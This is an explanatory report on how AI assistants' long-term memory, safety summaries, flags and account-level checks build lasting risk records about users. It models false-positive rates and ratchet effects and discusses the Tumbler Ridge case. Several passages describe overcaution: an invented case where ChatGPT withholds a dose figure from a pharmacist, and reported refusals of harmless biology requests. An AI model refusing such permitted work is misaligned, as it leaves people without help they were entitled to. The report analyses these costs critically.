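# Risks of persistent user risk profiles in AI assistants with long-term memory

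## How an AI assistant comes to keep a record of risk about a user

AI assistants are chat programs built on large language models, systems trained to continue a piece of text. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A language model works on the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. On its own, it retains nothing between conversations, so each new one starts without the user's earlier messages. Since 2024 these companies have added *long-term memory*, which is information about a user that an assistant keeps and uses in later conversations.

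Most of that information is about jobs, diets and unfinished projects, but some of it relates to how dangerous, vulnerable or young the user may be. The companies hold more of this second kind of information in safety systems that run alongside the assistant. A user's *risk profile* is all the stored notes, flags, scores and categories that relate to how risky the user seems.

Companies have a reason to keep a record of risk about a user. OpenAI argues in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request can look harmless by itself but mean something else after earlier signs of distress or of intent to hurt somebody, and that those signs may be in a different conversation. But an earlier sign may not have indicated any risk, for example if the user was plotting a novel or a brother had borrowed the laptop. The record of it may also last much longer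 than the user's chance to explain.

### How long-term memory works

The assistant's memory is stored in external files outside the model, an arrangement that *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) calls non-parametric memory. Software writes notes to these files during or after a conversation. When the user returns with a new message, software selects stored notes that look relevant and places them in the context window before the model answers. The model takes these notes into account like any other text, so even a one-line note can change a reply a lot. A note can also mislead, because unless the designers stored the surrounding conversation too, the model sees "asked about undetectable poisons" without any sign that a novel prompted the question.

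OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current design, describes the first version (April 2024) as a list of "saved memories" that ChatGPT added to when it got a strong cue, such as the word "remember". These lists became outdated. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and builds a picture of the user. In 2026 a stronger version of that process became the basis of the whole system. It updates entries over time, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as a trip taken in July. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's measure of long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the 2026 system, so the newer system still gets about a quarter of the test wrong.

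ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what the process has written, but OpenAI warns on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may omit details, including ones "unsuitable for the summary". Deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a fact less often without removing its source.

Claude's memory is a set of short files, one per topic, that Claude writes during the chat. Users can open, edit or delete each file, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans, they can also ask Claude to retrieve passages from old conversations, a mechanism separate from memory. As with ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries that came from it. Claude does not save information about health, ethnicity, politics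 or similar subjects to memory unless the user opts in, and it does not save criminal history even if the user asks.

Gemini draws on past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalised insights", and users can view and edit a memory summary. Another feature, Personal Intelligence, also draws on Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services if the user connects them. A person's emails and photos exceed even a context window of a million tokens (word fragments) many times over, so Google uses "context packing", in which software selects and condenses the pieces that seem to matter and gives the model only those. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes several ways this can go wrong. The model may attribute a family member's interests to the user because the user bought concert tickets for a brother. It may also miss a divorce, or suggest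 a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. None of these examples concerns risk, but the model could make the same kind of mistake with a worried search about a brother's drug use and attribute the drug use to the user.

A correct entry also does not guarantee correct behaviour. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time. The instruction appeared among the memory entries, but the assistant did not reliably follow it. This is one person's experience with the 2025 system, but the steakhouse example, which a developer reported, shows much the same failure.

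### Three kinds of risk record

Users mostly can't find out whether a company regards them as a risk by checking their memory settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude stores nothing in memory that violates Anthropic's usage policy. Gemini has had a similar rule, described in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, against saving a fact when Google's systems detect a possible violation. These are sensible privacy rules, but as a side effect, the memory a user can inspect contains little about the company's suspicions, which are stored in other systems.

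Some risk notes go to the model that talks with the user. The clearest case is OpenAI's safety summaries, which are short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT receives them for a limited time when they are relevant to a serious concern, and may then take a calmer tone, withhold details or steer the user toward help. OpenAI states that turning Memory off does not turn the summaries off, and its list of memory controls includes none for viewing or editing them. Ordinary memory can also hold risk information. For example, a Claude user who has switched on sensitive topics may have a file that mentions depression, and can read and delete that file.

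Flags and scores work differently, because the chat model need not see them at all. Anthropic runs classifiers, models that detect particular kinds of violation, alongside the conversation. A *flag* is the mark that such an automated check puts on a message, conversation or account as possibly risky. A *risk score* is a number that estimates how likely a bad outcome is for a person or case. The consequences run from mild to final:

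- Anthropic can adjust how Claude interprets a prompt while the chat is under way. Under Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, it can also block a reply, or apply more sensitive filters for a time to users who repeatedly break its rules.
- Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity past certain thresholds can cost a customer access to a powerful model while OpenAI reviews the activity, which in practice means making do with a weaker one.
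- Trained staff assess accounts and conversations that OpenAI's systems flag, as the company sets out in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They look at the exchange and at patterns of behaviour over time, and then dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

So reviewers can see the history. Neither company describes in these documents a screen where users can look up their own flags or scores. Users instead see a blocked reply, a warning or a closed account.

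The third kind of record is a category, and the main example is "probably under 18". ChatGPT predicts a user's age group from signals such as the topics discussed, the hours of use and the age of the account, even if the user has already given a date of birth. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account predicted to belong to someone under 18 moves to a version that may reduce graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, among other limits. This record is the easiest of the three for users to see, because the category appears in the account settings and OpenAI emails adult users whose accounts it moves. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that Anthropic, whose service is for adults only, disables the account and reinstates it if the user passes an outside age check.

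### From one message to a new record

Ruth, an invented user, is a hospice pharmacist who writes crime fiction in the evenings. Her case combines steps that Anthropic and OpenAI describe separately. One night she asks an assistant which heart drug a poisoner might use on an old man without making the family doctor suspicious. A classifier flags the message, which raises a score on her account. In this example, the score is just a count of recent flags. Two more such evenings bring the count to three, which is the *threshold*, the score or number of flags at which the company takes action on a user. The company switches her to a more sensitive filter. Ruth keeps asking the same kinds of questions, but the new filter blocks ones about morphine doses that the old filter allowed. Each blocked question adds another flag to her count.

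When acting on a score produces records that change the next score, the result is a *feedback loop*. It can turn a lenient rule into a *ratchet*, a rule or process by which a score rises more easily than it falls. Anthropic removes its more sensitive filters "after a period of no or few violations", which sounds like the opposite of a ratchet. Whether it is depends on numbers the company doesn't give, so the numbers that follow are hypothetical.

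Suppose Ruth sends 100 harmless messages a month about drugs and death. The ordinary filter wrongly flags 1% of them; this is its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that the check wrongly flags. Three flags in a month bring on the sensitive filter, which has a false positive rate of 5%. The company lifts it after any month with at most one flag. If each message is an independent draw, then

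- the chance of three or more flags in an ordinary month is about 0.079;
- the chance of one flag or none in a month under the sensitive filter is about 0.037;
- the long-run share of months Ruth spends under the sensitive filter is 0.079 / (0.079 + 0.037), or roughly 68%.

An average stay under restriction lasts a little over two years, even though Ruth does nothing wrong during it. If the company kept the same release rule but judged her with the ordinary filter, she would have about a 74% chance of release each month and would spend about a tenth of her time restricted.

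The example overstates the risk in one respect, because it treats a flag as a violation. If the company counts only violations that a human reviewer has confirmed, most of Ruth's false alarms should drop out and the loop would barely start. OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flag that is a false alarm. How much review protects the user depends on whether the reviewer judges the new message on its own or in light of earlier flags. There are reasonable arguments for both, since a pattern over time is sometimes the only evidence of a real plan but can also make a harmless question look like part of one.

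The same difficulty arises when the company checks whether its score works. The company needs a *label*, the recorded outcome that a score is trained to predict or checked against. The outcome that matters is whether Ruth poisons anyone, but a chatbot company will seldom learn that about any user. It has only its own decisions to use, such as confirmed violations and account bans. If a reviewer confirmed a violation partly because of the earlier flags, the label reflects the earlier suspicion. *Label contamination* here means the distortion of a label by the institution's own earlier suspicion or decisions. A score can do very well against contaminated labels because it is predicting what the company will do.

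Contamination also makes it hard to judge *disparate flagging*, which means flagging one group more often than another, whether or not its true risk is higher. Pharmacists presumably trip a poison filter more often than accountants. Checking whether pharmacists actually pose a higher risk would require data on outcomes that the filter did not influence.

*Expiry* is the removal or down-weighting of old information after a set time. A restriction and the record behind it can expire at different times. Anthropic describes its sensitive filters as temporary, but when its systems flag a chat as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic does not say there whether a five-year-old score can count toward a new decision. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three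 years, even if the user deletes them, but disconnects them from the account before outside reviewers receive them. The three-year period is less of a concern here because a chat without a name attached is a poor basis for a profile.

### Why child welfare and pretrial scores are the comparison

Three questions apply to the cases that follow: whether the recorded level of risk rises more easily than it falls, whether early errors stay in the record, and whether the user can get the record corrected.

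Little published evidence covers what happens over time to users whom AI assistants flag as a risk. OpenAI has released internal test results for its memory and its safety summaries, and researchers have run experiments on models with memory. These tests and experiments measure how a system responds to prepared conversations. The company documents discussed here contain no data on long-run outcomes, such as how many flagged users turned out to be harmless, how long restrictions last, how often appeals succeed, or whether any of this differs between groups.

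Such questions have come up for years with two older kinds of risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take reports of child maltreatment see a score drawn from public records about the family. They decide whether to *screen in* the report (send it on for investigation), and they can *override* the score (decide against its recommendation). American judges see scores such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. In both settings, an institution keeps lasting records about a person and acts on them, and its actions create more records. Researchers in both settings have been able to track later outcomes such as removals of children from their homes, new arrests and missed court dates.

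Losing a chatbot account is far less serious than losing a child, but the mechanisms may be comparable. A finding applies to an assistant only if the assistant has the same mechanism, which has to be checked case by case. For example, evidence that old arrests keep raising a defendant's score has little bearing on a filter that a company lifts after a month without incident. It would be more relevant to classifier scores kept for seven years, if a later decision uses them.

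## Safety summaries in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced safety summaries on 14 May 2026, together with new training for ChatGPT on conversations in which a danger becomes clear only gradually. Both cover suicide, self-harm and harm to other people, which the company calls acute scenarios.

A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI does not name this model or publish the rule that triggers a note. It describes the trigger only as earlier signs of distress or possible harmful intent, including subtle ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when the model should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

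Suppose a man writes on Monday that he can't see the point of going on, and on Thursday asks in a new chat how strong his sleeping tablets are. Many people ask the second question for ordinary reasons. If ChatGPT has a note about Monday's message, it can answer only the harmless part of the question and encourage him to talk to someone he trusts.

Besides limiting how long the notes last and when ChatGPT may use them, OpenAI wants them to be factual and to cover only a narrow range of safety matters. It says they do not serve as general personalisation or long-term memory. Although that fairly describes their purpose, the notes are still information about a user that ChatGPT carries into later conversations, and a mistake in one can mislead the model just as a mistake in an ordinary memory entry can.

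Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. When recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more guarded with information that someone could misuse. It will also be able to end a chat if the user seems to fixate on seriously harming somebody, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several chats end this way. OpenAI did not define a warning sign. Summaries would be an obvious way to carry such signs from one chat to the next, but Bot Mutiny's account does not mention them. The October changes deal with violence and weapons. For biology and cyber risk, OpenAI has separate account-level checks, and it wrote in May only that it "may explore" similar methods in those areas.

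### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI built test conversations that imitate high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the reply that the company considers safe. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The gain for harm to others is much larger across conversations than within one. This may be because signs of violent intent tend to be spread across conversations, or because the older version may already have done well within a single conversation and had little room to improve. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it's unclear from the figures which explanation is right.

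OpenAI's figures imply that the older version gave the wrong kind of reply in at least a third of the harm-to-others tests that ran across conversations. "Improved by 52%" may mean that the rate of safe replies grew by about half or that it rose by 52 percentage points. No rate can exceed 100%, so the old rate was at most 66% on the first reading (100 divided by 1.52) and at most 48% on the second. OpenAI chose these cases because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use was presumably far lower. The company reports the effect of the whole update, including new training, and gives no separate figure for the notes.

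The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, over more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI takes this to mean that they were generally accurate. If scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5, the share of notes that scored below 5 for factuality was between about a sixth, if every flawed note got a 1, and two thirds, if every flawed note got a 4. For relevance, the range is 2% to 7%. So the writing model is very good at picking out the passages that matter and noticeably worse at reporting them accurately. The kinds of factual errors are unknown, but getting a person wrong might harm the user much more than getting a date wrong.

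None of these figures is a false positive rate. The closest evidence is a comparison of everyday chats with and without the summaries, in which users showed no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about the average user, but most people in everyday chats presumably have no alarming summary on file, so a serious problem for a small minority would barely change the average.

Even a small false positive rate would affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). If a model wrote notes about 90% of the people at risk and about 0.1% of everyone else (both rates are invented), it would write about 1.1 million notes each week about people at risk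 of suicide and 0.8 million about people who are not.

Planned violence is surely much rarer. If one user in 100,000 were planning it, the same model would write about 7,200 notes on dangerous people and still write about 800,000 on harmless ones. Roughly 99% of its notes on violence would then be about harmless people.

OpenAI also doesn't specify how long "a limited time" is. Users can't view their summaries, so they can't identify errors in them to dispute. The company's appeals process covers enforcement decisions such as bans, but not cases where a summary leads ChatGPT to give a vaguer answer.

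### The case for keeping such notes

In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. He described his ex-girlfriend's interests, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men around her, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today story. Much of this is common after a break-up. Then his messages turned to rape, murder and suicide, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. If he had opened a new chat and asked when a certain gym closes, a model with no record of the earlier chats would have seen an ordinary question. His ex-girlfriend had kept screenshots of threatening messages he sent her directly, which independently supported OpenAI's suspicion. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking.

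Models can also lose track of a danger within a single conversation. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had earlier admitted that ChatGPT's safety performance can degrade in long exchanges.

The best argument for the notes, though, is that they can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having if they only make ChatGPT more careful. If the invented figures above are right, 99 of every 100 notes about violence concern harmless people. That may be acceptable if those 99 people get a vaguer answer about knives and the hundredth gets no help with an attack. The same error rate would be intolerable if each note led to a police visit, so how accurate a note has to be depends on what the company does with it. A short-lived note on one subject is also less intrusive than letting the model search every old chat for signs of trouble.

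Memory does not help if the system misses explicit signs of risk. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert reached the parent. These alerts are a separate system from the summaries, but the result suggests that some failures come from detection or from the rules for acting on it, and a longer record would not fix those.

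### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

AP reported that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 for what OpenAI later called "furtherance of violent activities". Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether the police should know. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company banned the account but did not find credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). Staff had debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided against it, according to Mother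 Jones (2026).

The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

Forgetting explains only the second half of this case. In June 2025 OpenAI had the record, and people had read it. The case did not go to the police because it did not meet the threshold for referral, so a longer memory would have changed nothing at that point. The company did lose track of her with the second account, but a safety summary would have helped there only if OpenAI had known that both accounts belonged to the same person.

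OpenAI's court defence contains a better argument for looking at patterns across messages. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports that, in a December 2026 motion, OpenAI said ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 of the user's prompts and had urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. OpenAI cites these numbers as evidence that its safeguards worked. But a user who gets 1,800 refusals is very unusual, and a system that judges each message separately would never detect that pattern.

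According to O'Leary's letter of 26 February, OpenAI's referral criteria now cover users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under these criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases, and by her account OpenAI had brought them in several months earlier, before the attack. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

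The parties dispute who made the original decision. The plaintiffs in thirty lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's global affairs staff, who handle public relations, overruled the team. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports these allegations and quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer calling them false. No court has ruled on the company's liability. OpenAI has asked for dismissal, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

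### From a flag to the police

Under OpenAI's current process, set out in April 2026, trained reviewers read a conversation in context after an automated system flags it. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the level of risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it judges that the risk to others is imminent and credible. It does not say whether reviewers see the safety summaries.

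OpenAI made more than 200 voluntary referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no count of arrests or charges. The referrals in that quarter outnumbered the requests for the content of users' data that governments sent OpenAI in the whole first half of 2026 (146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*). OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not listed the measures the report will contain.

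To show that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to news of a Brazilian farmer. The authorities accuse him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only the man's queries, not ChatGPT's replies. IT之家 reported that the Florida file also lacked the replies, although the officer who read it saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. In a less clear case, the missing replies could make fiction look like a plan, for example if ChatGPT had suggested the next twist in a story.

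Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of reviewers that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. OpenAI has a gentler option for users who may be in danger themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults can name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its automated systems and reviewers detect a serious concern.

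### How one wrong fact could spread

The two cases below are invented. They follow from OpenAI's description of the notes, and no user has reported them.

Ruth, the pharmacist who writes crime fiction, tells ChatGPT that she is drafting chapter nine. Forty messages later, she is writing in the voice of her narrator, who plans to poison his father-in-law. The safety model writes the note "User described a plan to poison an elderly relative." The note gets the subject and method right but omits that the plan belongs to a character. A rater could give it full marks for relevance and take off only one or two points for factuality.

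The next day at work, Ruth asks for the maximum dose of a heart drug in a patient with failing kidneys. Without the note, ChatGPT would probably give the figure and tell her to check it, but the note makes her question look like the next step in the plan, so ChatGPT withholds the figure and suggests that she talk to someone. Ruth has a patient waiting and asks again, more sharply. The safety model then writes a second note that the user asked again for the maximum dose of a heart drug after a refusal. This note is accurate, but the safety model would not have written it without the first mistake.

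OpenAI's stated limits would protect Ruth to different degrees. The narrow scope would not help her, because a note about poisoning is what the system is meant to record. The relevance condition would keep the note out of her chats about recipes and train times, but not out of chats about her job and her novel, which both involve drugs and where the note does the most damage. Expiry would help most, as long as each note expires on its own schedule. If the safety model reads the first note while writing the second, or if the second note extends the first one's expiry date, a mistake from one evening could persist for as long as Ruth keeps doing her job. OpenAI does not say how it handles this.

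Ruth can explain that she is a novelist, but ChatGPT can't simply take a user's word for it. The Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly presented violent content as fiction too, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). A better note would help more, such as "Wrote a first-person scene about a poisoning; had said it was for a novel." It is barely longer, and it lets the model that uses it later judge whether the explanation is true.

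Daniel asks ChatGPT how to help a flatmate who has been saving up pills, and the safety summary wrongly records the pills as his. This is the same mistake as attributing a brother's concert tickets to the user. Daniel later asks about a headache and gets a crisis line number, which is a nuisance. The mistake is more serious when he asks what to say to his flatmate, because ChatGPT may treat him as the person in crisis and not give him the advice that could help her.

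A human reviewer who read the whole chat would probably catch either mistake, but OpenAI describes human review for flagged activity, and ChatGPT may give a guarded answer in a chat that was never flagged. The October rules make such a mistake more serious, because OpenAI may pause Ruth's account if a misreading leads ChatGPT to end several of her chats.

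## Account-level risk checks at OpenAI

A safety summary changes ChatGPT's answers only in chats where an earlier danger seems relevant. OpenAI's checks for cybersecurity and biology can change how the company treats everything sent from an account. Both fields are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used for defence and attack. For example, an engineer looking for security flaws in her employer's software asks many of the questions an intruder would ask.

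In June 2026, OpenAI described on a help page an additional automated check for two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The check could run because of the content of a single request or reply, or because the account had recently sent many cyber or biology requests that OpenAI's systems marked as potentially risky. In the second case, it might run temporarily on every request from the account, including those unrelated to cyber or biology. Once the models reached ChatGPT, flagged work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could lead to checks on the same user's ChatGPT conversations, and vice versa.

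The check is milder than a ban. The user waits longer, and the answer continues if it passes the check. Otherwise, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. Users who didn't want to wait could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model without the check. OpenAI says a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

The checks ended once recent activity no longer met OpenAI's criteria and a temporary period had run out. New activity that looked risky could extend the period, so OpenAI gave no fixed length. A thumbs-down on a wrongly blocked answer did not lift the checks immediately, but a user whose harmless requests were repeatedly blocked could write to support.

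### What OpenAI has said since February

The June rule does not fit well with OpenAI's earlier plan to rely less on account-level checks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model whose hacking ability it treated as "High", and began sending suspicious-looking traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. Users could get the stronger model back by joining Trusted Access, a programme that verifies their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that the programme might not suit everyone and said the company planned to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases".

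Four months later, the account-level check was still there. By the end of July, OpenAI had rewritten the help page, now titled *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, to describe only a check on individual requests. It had removed the passages on account-wide checks, extensions and Trusted Access. OpenAI may have carried out its plan, or it may only have shortened the page.

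OpenAI appears to have kept account-level treatment for GPT-6. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a stricter setting for "accounts assessed as higher risk". Under this setting, Astra itself refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests that it would normally allow, so flagged users face more than delays. Monitoring systems also look at more context. An account that reaches certain thresholds may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, ask the user to apply for trusted access, restrict the account or ban it. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna keep the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

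OpenAI's checks also apply to companies that build products on its models through its API, the interface for programmers. If a company's traffic passes the cyber thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation, and its instructions for appeals refer to a seven-day period. An organisation can limit the disruption by attaching a separate identifier to each of its users, since OpenAI may then cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Under the stricter biology rule for GPT-5, OpenAI blocks the identifier from all future requests after a high-confidence violation and states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

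Forum complaints show how these checks can go wrong, but not how often, since people whose work goes smoothly rarely post about it. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying Codex user posted a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 answered without any notice of the switch. This is consistent with OpenAI's description, since only a test version of one Codex tool displayed such notices at the time. On its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asks users to report wrongly rerouted requests.

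In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another developer describes building an ordinary tool to export customer records from his own system and receiving a cyber abuse warning a day later. OpenAI rejected his appeal without telling him which prompt had triggered the warning, so he doesn't know what to avoid. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher left Codex working overnight before a deadline and found that it had stopped at a biology notice.

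### Why OpenAI looks at whole accounts

Cyber misuse is a good reason to keep a record of an account's activity across conversations. An attacker can split a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless, and a system without such a record can only assess each piece separately. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI concluded that serious cyber risk is easier to assess across an operation or campaign than in single actions. It therefore tracked each account's total risk over time through strikes and expert reviews.

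Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested several detectors on 336 scenarios, a mixture of attacks and real, harmless ChatGPT conversations. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while their own, which tracks each user across sessions, caught 75.0%. It uses an expert-written list of the abilities that various kinds of attack require. After each session, a language model marks which of these abilities the assistant's replies supplied, and software adds the marks to an inventory for that user. The system flags the user when the inventory includes enough of the abilities required for any one attack.

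Entries never leave the inventory, and harmless sessions add nothing to it, so it can only stay the same or grow. This is deliberate, and it makes sense against a patient attacker, who could otherwise wait for old entries to expire. But a harmless person with broad technical interests will slowly fill the inventory too, and a test on a limited number of sessions can't show how many such people the system would flag after five years.

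The tests included an alternative with a smaller memory, which keeps only the 20 messages in a user's history that look most relevant to an attack. It caught 72.0% of the attacks, nearly as many, but was easier to defeat. Because of this selection, the judging model receives only the 20 messages that make a harmless user look worst, however much she writes.

Isak and Dressman suggest extending their method from attackers to users who may themselves be in danger, for example from a delusion or a crisis that builds up over months. Early help could matter a great deal in such cases. But an inventory that never shrinks would work much less well for these users than for attackers, because a person can recover from a crisis, whereas an attacker keeps the technical help they have already received.

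### How false flags add up

OpenAI does not publish how often its monitors flag harmless conversations in ordinary use. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it reported results on examples it had chosen because they were hard: 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the replies that the monitor flagged belonged in a risky category. OpenAI had tuned the monitor to miss as little as possible and accepted false alarms as a result. It also said that false alarms fill up its review queue and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

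The false-flag rate for mostly ordinary conversations has to come from another system. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, tested a detector based on suspicious phrases on 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them real ChatGPT chats. It wrongly flagged 121, or 1.2%. If each harmless conversation independently has that chance of being flagged, the probability that a user has no flags after *n* conversations is 0.988ⁿ. At that rate, 45% of harmless users would have at least one flag after 50 conversations and 70% would after 100, so a company that distrusted everyone it had ever flagged would soon distrust most of its regular users.

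A rule that requires three flags in 30 conversations catches far fewer harmless users, about 0.55% in any given 30. But it does little to protect someone whose ordinary work looks suspicious. If the detector flags 20% of a security professional's harmless conversations (an invented rate), she has a 96% chance of three or more flags in 30.

Rates well above 1.2% are plausible for specialists. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave GPT-6 Astra harmless biology requests with the safeguards switched on. The OpenAI system card reports that Astra declined 4.7% of them, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wrongly refusing a test request is different from wrongly flagging an account, but both errors come from mistaking harmless biology for dangerous biology.

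The assumption of independence is also wrong. Corll traced the false alarms to recurring phrases from roleplay, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do. People who write such phrases once tend to write them again. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of harmless users have 20% of their conversations flagged and everyone else has about 0.2% flagged. The average flag rate is still 1.2%. After 50 conversations, only about 15% of users have a flag, compared with 45% under independence. But the three-flag rule now catches 4.8% of harmless users in any 30 conversations, almost nine times as many as under independence, and nearly all of them come from the frequently flagged 5%.

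Real attacks are also rare, which makes flags less reliable. Corll's detector caught 90.8% of the attacks in its test, and 81.5% of its flags were right, but about one conversation in 18 was an attack. If the true figure is one in 10,000 (also an assumption), a million conversations contain 100 attacks. The detector would catch about 91 of them and flag about 12,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

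*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that misuse is rare in practice but common in benchmarks built to study it. The paper avoids F1, a popular score that depends on how common attacks are in the test, and instead reports how many attacks a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless cases. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but in daily use a 10% rate would flag more than 99% of harmless users at least once within 50 conversations.

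Requiring several flags strengthens the evidence if the errors are independent. In that case, if one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and the three-flag rule catches every attacker, about 1.8% of the accounts it catches belong to attackers. The share falls to 0.2% if errors are concentrated in a small group, as in the illustration above. Three flags on one account can be much weaker evidence than they seem, because the later ones may just repeat the first mistake. Such evidence may justify a few seconds' delay, but not refusing a security engineer most of the help she needs at work.

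### Which rules ratchet

An "ever flagged" rule is the clearest example of a ratchet, since a harmless user can join the flagged group but never leave it. The permanent block on a GPT-5 identifier works the same way, although it follows a high-confidence violation rather than just a flag. A fixed window, such as the last 30 conversations, avoids this because old flags drop out whatever the user does next. Flags that expire on a set date also drop out, provided that nothing resets the date.

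The June rule lies between the two because new flags could extend the period, though OpenAI didn't say by how much. One possible version would lift the restriction after 30 consecutive conversations without a flag, so each new flag would restart the count. The table compares this version with the rules above, assuming that users are harmless and errors are independent.

| Share of harmless conversations flagged | At least one flag in 50 | Three or more flags in 30 | Average conversations until release |
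|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 45% | 0.55% | 36 |
| 5% | 92% | 19% | 73 |
| 10% | 99% | 59% | 226 |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 96% | about 4,000 |

The user in the top row waits 36 conversations on average, only slightly more than the 30 of a fixed period. The professional in the bottom row waits about 4,000, which takes more than a year and a half at ten conversations per working day. Extending the period after each new flag therefore lengthens the wait mainly for the people the rule was already most likely to catch.

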